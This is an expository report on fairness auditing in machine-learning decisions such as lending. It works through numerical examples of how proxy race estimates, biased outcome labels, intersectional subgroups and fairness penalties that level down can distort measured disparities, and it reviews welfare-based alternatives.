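US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages, so regulators and lenders often guess it. The usual method combines the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname with that of the applicant's neighbourhood. Regulators used such guesses in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

Suppose the large lender guesses group membership correctly for 95% of group A and 80% of group B, or 94% of people overall. Of the 1,300 people it places in group B, 500 really belong to group A. If the errors are random, 47.7% of these 1,300 are approved, compared with 59.6% of the people it places in group A. The measured disparity is therefore 0.12 instead of the true 0.20. A 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.15, which excludes the true value, and a hundred times as much data would only narrow the interval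 around the wrong figure. The Duong–Conrad utility would rise from 0.60 to 0.76, with an s of 0.002, which would indicate near-certainty.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) derives this shrinkage for regressions in general, showing that each guessed group's estimate is a weighted mixture of the true groups' figures. But in practice, errors in guessed group membership are rarely random. Suppose the lender's model marks down certain neighbourhoods, and the guesses also depend on neighbourhood. The 500 misplaced members of group A might then have an approval rate of 30% and the 200 misplaced members of group B a rate of 70%, which would make the measured disparity 0.30. Using car insurance premiums in North Carolina, Xin and colleagues found that disparities could look smaller or larger with guessed race than with self-reported race.

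Training a model to be fair across guessed groups can make it less fair across the real ones. In the example with random errors, the lender could bring the disparity between the guessed groups to zero by approving another 155 of the 500 members of group A who were placed in the wrong group, but the true disparity would grow from 0.20 to almost 0.22. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that, in general, fairness towards guessed groups does not imply fairness towards the real ones.

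Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, limit the damage by using true labels for a small share of people. For everyone else, they have only b, the estimated probability of belonging to group B, and they use it to estimate the disparity in two ways. The weighted estimate counts each person partly in both groups, so someone with b = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a member of group B. The regression estimate is the slope of the line that best predicts decisions from b. For the lender with random errors, the weighted estimate is 0.09 and the regression estimate is 0.20, and the true disparity lies between them.

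They prove that the truth lies between the two estimates if the following covariances have the same sign:

- the covariance between decisions and true group, among people with the same b
- the covariance between decisions and b, among people in the same true group

When errors vary by neighbourhood, as in the second example, the signs differ. The estimates, 0.23 and 0.51, are both too high. Checking the signs requires some true labels.

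Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter records from six southern states, using 150,000 people per state and the true race of 1,500 of them. The ranges always contained the true disparity, allowing for sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from an earlier method, which consistently ran from −0.5 to 0.5.

They then trained models that had to keep the regression estimate below a limit and give the two covariances the same sign. They tested three fairness measures on the Florida records, with four limits for each, and the average disparity on new people was within the limit all 12 times. Three rival methods met the limit only once in total. The new models were often about as accurate as those from the rival methods, but less accurate when the limit applied to false positive rates.

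The method lets the lender estimate an error whose size was unknown, but it relies on data from 1,500 people to check the covariances. A penalty that accounts for uncertainty should therefore measure that uncertainty by the width of the range, because an s based on all 150,000 people would be far too small.

### Biased and missing outcomes

Equal opportunity and predictive parity also depend on how the data record what people did. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, whose data count a new arrest as a new crime. If police arrest one group more readily, its recorded base rate is too high.

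Suppose again that the large lender's records wrongly list 100 of group B's 550 repayers as defaulters, and that the model approves 20 of those 100. The lender thinks it approves 300 of group B's 450 repayers, or 67%, but it actually approves 320 of 550, or 58%. The measured equal-opportunity disparity is 0.15 and the true one is 0.24, but s is about 0.005 in both cases.

Measured and true disparities can move in opposite directions. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels used to train a model to outline regions in photographs. As corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in accuracy between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones. Narla cites a similar result from hiring, where resampling the data to equalise base rates seemed to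 achieve parity, but audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications, indicated that a disparity of about 10% remained.

Ceccon and colleagues compared the harm from biased outcomes with the harm from having few people in a group. In seven datasets, they removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of its favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, or varied how much the other inputs revealed about group membership. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Having few people from the group did less harm than researchers usually assume, while biased outcomes combined with inputs that revealed group membership did much more. The researchers treated the original records as correct and trained the models without a fairness penalty. The results still suggest that recruiting more people from group B would improve the lender's measurement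 of unfairness more than it would reduce the unfairness itself, if the new records have the same bias.

Other outcomes never enter the records. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) study this problem and distinguish six kinds of uncertainty:

| Uncertainty about | Question for a bank | What could reduce it |
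|---|---|---|
| The desired state | How much existing inequality should it correct? | Discussion with the people affected |
| Representation | How skewed is its sample of applicants? | Data on the missing people, or reweighting |
| Measurement | Do its inputs measure what it intends? | Better-quality data |
| The model | Is there a better model? | More data and testing other decisions |
| Predictions | How sure is it about this applicant? | More data on similar applicants |
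| Feedback | Would refused applicants have repaid? | Lending to some of them |

They classify most of these as reducible, including measurement uncertainty. But a bank that collects ten times as many records in the same way would mainly reduce the uncertainty about its model and its predictions. Feedback uncertainty is harder to classify. It comes from a lack of knowledge, yet Lee and colleagues call the missing outcome "unobservable in principle", because the bank can't see whether a person it refused would have repaid.

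One response is to approve anyone whose predicted probability of repaying, plus its margin of error, is above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, the bank would approve an applicant at 45% ± 8 points but refuse one at 45% ± 2 points. This helps groups the bank knows little about, whereas an evidence gate in training leaves them with less protection. It also produces repayment records that the bank would otherwise never have.

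Lee and colleagues simulated a bank over ten quarters. Three versions of lending to some uncertain applicants performed much like ordinary lending. But when the recorded outcomes were biased, a model that also counted the estimated results of refusals narrowed the gaps between groups with little or no loss of profit. It is unclear why this model did better, because the published training formula counts the refusal of someone who would repay as a gain, while the paper's definition of utility counts it as a loss. The model also has to estimate the results of refusals from the loans it did make, so it can't correct a bias that affects all of those loans.

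### Groups within groups

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each combination of sex and group. It approves 80% of men in group A and 80% of women in group B, but only 40% of women in group A and 40% of men in group B. The overall approval rate is 60% for men, women, group A and group B. A penalty on the gap between sexes or the gap between groups would therefore be zero, even though approval rates differ by 40 percentage points between some combinations of sex and group.

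*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) calls this fairness gerrymandering and also describes the reverse problem. A model can treat most intersections fairly and still be unfair to a whole sex or race if some intersections are so small that their fairness in training does not carry over to new people. The paper's method therefore monitors fairness at both levels and enforces it only on subgroups above a minimum size.

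The number of intersections grows much faster than most datasets. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which makes 2,520 combinations. The large lender's 11,000 applicants would average about four per combination. At that size, s is about 0.6 if the lender approves half of each group, compared with 0.002 for groups A and B. Adding sex or any yes-or-no attribute would double the number of combinations, so the lender would need twice as many applicants to keep the groups the same size.

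*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) concludes that treating every intersection as a new protected attribute does not work, and points to a measure called maximum subgroup discrepancy that needs fewer samples. Partial pooling would mislead in the example above, because the treatment of women in group A is a poor guide to the treatment of women in group B. There is also no agreed point at which to stop dividing people into smaller groups. A lender has to decide which intersections to examine, and a history of complaints from a group, such as older immigrant women, is a better reason to examine it than the fact that it has enough members for a significant result.

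## Can a fairness penalty leave people worse off?

A fairness penalty can leave people worse off. A disparity penalty depends only on the difference between two groups' rates, so a lender can reduce it by approving more people from the worse-off group or by refusing more people from the better-off one. Philosophers call the second option levelling down when it does not help the worse-off group.

### Two routes to the same penalty

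The large lender approves 60% of group A's 10,000 applicants and 40% of group B's 1,000. It could close the gap in either of these ways:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Disparity | Change in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise group B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 200 more |
| Lower group A | 40% | 40% | 0 | 2,000 fewer |

An ordinary penalty is zero in both cases. The Duong–Conrad utility is also the same in both, because an approval rate has the same variance at 40% as at 60%.

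The choice between them therefore depends on the prediction loss, which, as in the earlier accuracy example, is lower when the gap is closed by raising group B's approval rate. The result would be different if the small group were the better-off one. With 60% of its 1,000 members approved, against 40% of the 10,000 in the large group, and the same mix of risks as before, the most accurate way to close the gap would be to refuse 200 more people from the small group, 120 of whom would have repaid, and approve nobody new.

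Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in each group will develop cancer, and the system flags 800 of the white patients and 600 of the Black ones. Its designers lower the threshold for flagging Black patients until it flags 700 of them, and decide that going further would cause too many false alarms. They could still close the remaining gap by raising the threshold for white patients until the system misses another 100 of them. The system would then satisfy equal opportunity, but this last change would not help any Black patient.

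A fixed number of places prevents this kind of waste. If the large lender had to make exactly 6,400 loans, as it does now, it could equalise the rates only by moving about 182 loans from group A to group B, so each loss in group A would be matched by a gain in group B.

### How often trained models level down

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on the Adult and German credit data. In each case the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's rate fell. This is only partly levelling down, since one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that the results don't show whether the other group's loss was necessary.

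Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture in a larger study, *Software Fairness Dilemma*, which applied eight fairness methods to 32 prediction tasks using tables of personal records, for a total of 256 combinations. The privileged group's rate of favourable predictions fell significantly in 52.0% of them. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with levelling down.

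That contrast is slightly oversimplified. The researchers counted each group's changes separately, so the totals don't show how often one group lost while the other gained nothing. Results also differed between methods. Adversarial debiasing, the closest of the eight methods to a fairness penalty, lowered the privileged group's average rate from 48.9% to 46.2% and raised the unprivileged group's from 34.8% to 35.4%. About four-fifths of the reduction in the gap came from the privileged group's loss.

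In earlier studies of image and language models, fairness methods often lowered performance for every group. Chen and colleagues suggest that these results were worse than theirs because of the overfitting described earlier, in which large networks make almost no errors in training. Their own models had an average training error of 9%, and the fairness methods' effects on each group were similar in training and testing.

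*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tests for this problem on seven image datasets. It compares each fairness method with a carefully tuned ordinary model to see whether the method improves accuracy for both groups, helps one at the other's expense, or harms both. Many methods did not reliably beat the ordinary model, but a method that trains on altered copies of the images narrowed the gaps between groups without losing accuracy.

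The largest measured losses come from adjusting cut-offs after training. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gave each group its own cut-offs to achieve equalized odds on US census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. However, among the cases where this method narrowed a gap, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy, so a sensible auditor would have rejected nearly all the others. Lower accuracy is also an imperfect sign of harm, since a person whom the model wrongly approves may benefit from the mistake.

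Levelling down has happened in practice too. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to make the audience for certain advertisements more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved balance as measured under the settlement, but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest one remedy. When advertisers competed strongly for women's attention, a fairness constraint led the platform to show men fewer of these advertisements and women no more than before. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of advertisements shown constant prevented this.

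### When both groups lose

A penalty can also select a model that is worse for everybody. Suppose two groups are the same size and a lender can choose between two models:

| Model | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Average loss | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.525 | 0.01 |

With a penalty on the gap in loss, training selects Y once λ exceeds about 0.66, even though Y predicts worse for both groups. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) cites Hu and Chen (2020) and Kasy and Abebe (2021) for the finding that fairness constraints can reduce welfare, even for the disadvantaged group.

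This can't happen if the model is flexible enough. If both of Y's losses could fall by 0.1, the gap would stay the same and the predictions would improve, so training would never stop at Y. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) similarly proves, for its own model, that changing the weight on the gap never raises both groups' losses. The proof requires that both losses can move by the same small amount.

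That adjustment is often impossible in real models, because the same parameters determine the predictions for both groups. In *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data with a penalty for treating similar people differently. In all three, the penalised models were inefficient, meaning that another model of the same type would have predicted better for one sex without predicting worse for the other.

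Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Ordinary levelling down requires a model that can distinguish the groups well enough to treat them differently. If it can't, or if its designers never check error rates on people held out of the training data, the gap between groups may shrink only because the model has got worse for everyone. They consider this more worrying than levelling down, which at least tends to bring some improvement for a disadvantaged group.

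### The case for equality itself

Strict egalitarians would accept these losses because they hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when reducing it benefits nobody. The standard reply is that an outcome can't be better if it is better for no one. Most egalitarians avoid the dispute by valuing both equality and welfare, so they can see something good in a levelled-down outcome and still reject it overall.

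Equality can also have good effects that a count of approvals leaves out. Large inequalities may stigmatise the people at the bottom or make it harder for citizens to deal with each other as equals. When groups compete for the same goods, a loss to one can also benefit another. If loans let members of group A outbid members of group B for the same houses, lending less to group A helps group B even if group B's approval rate stays the same.

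Whether levelling down serves equality in this wider sense depends on why people do it. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Black and white residents then had the same access to pools, but the closure expressed contempt for the Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. This was also levelling down, but it was temporary and meant to extend a right.

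Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify levelling down. But they object that developers of fair models rarely offer any, and level down because it is the easiest way to make two numbers match. Their objection seems right for medical tests, where diagnosing one group less accurately does not help the other. It is less clearly right for loans or jobs, which people compete for.

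### When an approval does harm

A loan approval can harm the borrower, although this report has so far counted approvals as benefits. A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one whom the lender refused.

Fadina and Schmidt (2024) illustrate this with a mortgage in *When fairness metrics fail*. Over ten years, a borrower who repays gains 310,000, one who defaults gains 160,000, and someone without a mortgage gains 190,000. Compared with having no mortgage, repaying leaves a borrower 120,000 better off and defaulting leaves them 30,000 worse off.

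Suppose the large lender offers this mortgage and closes its gap by approving 200 people from group B who each have a 40% chance of repaying. They gain 30,000 each on average, although the 120 who default end up worse off. If each default did more than 80,000 of harm, closing the gap would leave group B poorer on average. The harm can also continue for years, since a default makes the next loan harder to get. Fadina and Schmidt cite earlier research in which standard fairness measures had trouble improving a protected group's long-term well-being when decisions affected people's later prospects.

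Groups with equal approval rates can also benefit unequally. In another of their examples, a college admits 80% of applicants from each group, but 90% of admitted students in one group graduate, compared with 70% in the other. If a degree is worth 170,000 and dropping out is worth nothing, applicants from the first group gain 27,200 more on average. Admitting everyone from the second group would still leave a difference of 3,400, so the college would have to help more of that group's students graduate to close the gap.

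Fadina and Schmidt also prove that a tiny disparity in probabilities can accompany an arbitrarily large difference in welfare, but their proof lets the value of an outcome grow without limit. They show that if no probability difference exceeds ε and no relevant difference in value exceeds K, the difference in welfare is at most 3εK. For example, if probabilities differ by at most one percentage point and values by at most 230,000, welfare differs by at most 6,900. The welfare difference in the college example is larger because the groups' chances of being admitted and graduating differ by 16 percentage points, which is a gap that statistical parity doesn't measure.

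### Chance decisions about individuals

Closing a gap can make individual decisions more arbitrary even when it helps a group as a whole. Before the large lender closes its gap, it refuses all 300 people in group B who have a 40% chance of repaying. Afterwards it approves 200 of them. If their records differ only in details unrelated to repayment, which 200 it approves may depend on the random order of the training data. Each person then has a two-thirds chance of approval, and two training runs would produce the same decision for that person only 56% of the time, compared with 100% without the penalty.

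A fairness penalty tends to have this effect because it mostly changes decisions the model was unsure about. Tomar notes, citing Long and colleagues (2023) among others, that random seeds and nearly equivalent models can also change which fairness method an audit recommends. When Tomar repeated an audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time.

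Some arbitrariness may be acceptable, since the 100 people the lender still refuses would have been refused anyway. But they can reasonably ask why others with the same prospects got loans, and the disparity does not explain this.

### Setting a minimum instead of a maximum gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing limits on the gap between groups with minimum rates for each group. A hospital might require a system to find at least 75% of future cancers in every group. Missing more cancers in one group could never help the system meet that requirement.

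They tested this on the Adult data by adjusting each group's cut-off. As they raised the minimum rate of high-income predictions, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. Equalizing the rates this way usually reduced accuracy more than changing both groups' rates to make them equal. They showed results only for the training data, because results on new people were noisier.

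One could turn a minimum rate r into a training penalty, λ · max(0, r − q_B), where q_B is group B's soft rate. Refusing people from group A then no longer reduces the penalty. If r is 50%, the small lender's shortfall is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.155 from its ten applicants in group B. This uncertainty is almost as large as the uncertainty in the gap, so one must still choose between an evidence gate and an upper bound.

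As a simpler approach, Chen and colleagues applied the best of their eight methods only to the unprivileged group. That group gained as much as before, the privileged group lost nothing, and accuracy was about the same. However, the gap in selection rates was significantly wider than when applying the method to both groups in 16 of the 32 tasks. The approach also needs more places, although the overall selection rate rose by only one extra percentage point. Like separate cut-offs, it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

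### Putting welfare into the objective

A more ambitious alternative is to measure how well off people are instead of the gap. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which someone chooses between models knowing that they will be one of the people the model is used to judge, but not which one. A cautious person would want a high average benefit but would also worry about being someone who gets very little.

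Heidari and colleagues express this caution by raising each person's benefit b to a power α between 0 and 1, then averaging. Each extra unit of benefit then counts for less the more a person already has. Training minimises the prediction loss subject to

average of b^α ≥ τ

where τ is the lowest acceptable level of welfare. For regression problems with a convex loss, the whole problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution efficiently.

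Their main example has four models that give five people these benefits. The last column uses α = 0.5, the square root.

| Model | Benefits | Average | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.996 |

When two models have the same average, the more equal one has higher welfare, so A ranks above B and C above D. But D ranks above A, because four of the five people are much better off under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. A penalty on inequality alone would choose A because it is perfectly equal.

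The large lender's two ways of reaching equality have opposite effects on the same measure. In their classification test, Heidari and colleagues assign a benefit of 0 to someone the model wrongly refuses, 1 to someone it judges correctly and 1.5 to someone it wrongly approves. With those values and α = 0.5, the lender's original policy has a welfare of 0.928. Raising group B's approval rate increases welfare to 0.938, while lowering group A's instead reduces it to 0.803.

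In tests on the COMPAS data and on crime rates in US communities, raising τ reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the difference in false negative rates between racial groups, but it also reduced accuracy. In the regression task, a high τ worked mainly by adding a constant to everyone's prediction, which can't narrow the gap between two groups' averages. Without other constraints, the measure is highest when the model approves everyone.

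The caution in this measure concerns which person one might turn out to be, whereas the Duong–Conrad utility accounts for uncertainty about a disparity. The first would remain even if the lender knew exactly how its model treats everyone. If the small lender has the same mix of applicants as the large one, both have a welfare of 0.928, but the Duong–Conrad utility is 0.547 for the small lender and 0.600 for the large one. A lender that cared about both kinds of uncertainty could require a lower confidence bound on welfare to be above τ.

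Cousins works with each group's prediction loss, arguing that there is no neutral way to convert losses into benefits. His objective, which he calls malfare, is a power mean:

M_p = (w_1·L_1^p + w_2·L_2^p + …)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1

L is a group's loss and w is its weight. When p is 1, the score is an ordinary weighted average of the losses. As p grows, the score approaches the loss of the worst-off group. Models X and Y above score 0.412 and 0.525 when p is 2, and 0.50 and 0.53 as p goes to infinity, and X scores better at every value of p. Raising a group's loss can never improve the score, so there is no incentive to level down.

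Small samples still cause problems. Cousins trained classifiers on the Adult data with five racial groups and values of p from 1 to 32. As p rose, results generally improved for the groups with the highest losses, first for Black people and then for Native Americans, who were about 1% of the population. But the small groups had much higher losses on new people than on the training data, and this overfitting generally grew with p. Noise in the groups' losses also inflates the power mean on average when p is above 1, because the power mean is then convex. Noise inflates the absolute gap in the same way.

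Tanji and colleagues combine the two approaches. They minimise a weighted sum of group losses, which under mild conditions never produces an inefficient model, and then search for the weights that give the lowest value of the user's chosen fairness measure. This method still aims to reduce the gap but excludes models like Y.

### Whose welfare, and by what measure?

Welfare objectives depend on how much each outcome is considered worth, and changing those values can reverse the result. Heidari and colleagues assign a benefit of 1.5 to a borrower who defaults, more than to one who repays. If defaulting instead had a benefit of 0, approving 200 applicants with a 40% chance of repaying would help 80 of them and harm the other 120 by the same amount each, so welfare would fall. Fadina and Schmidt use the same values for everyone, though the same loan may matter far more to a poor family than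 to a rich one. Cousins avoids assigning benefits by using prediction loss, but this is a poor substitute for welfare because it ignores whether a mistake gave someone a loan or denied them one.

A gap in approval rates also involves a value judgment, because it counts every approval equally, but people can check it against the records. Two experts could agree on what a lender decided in every case and still disagree about whether its customers were better off.

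The other main objection is legal. To assess discrimination, a court or regulator will compare how the lender treats different groups. Suppose the lender found a way to raise its approval rate from 60% to 90% for group A and from 40% to 45% for group B, and all the new borrowers repaid. Both groups would gain, and any sensible welfare measure would rise. But the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's would fall from 67% to 50%, even further below the four-fifths (80%) threshold used in employment cases.
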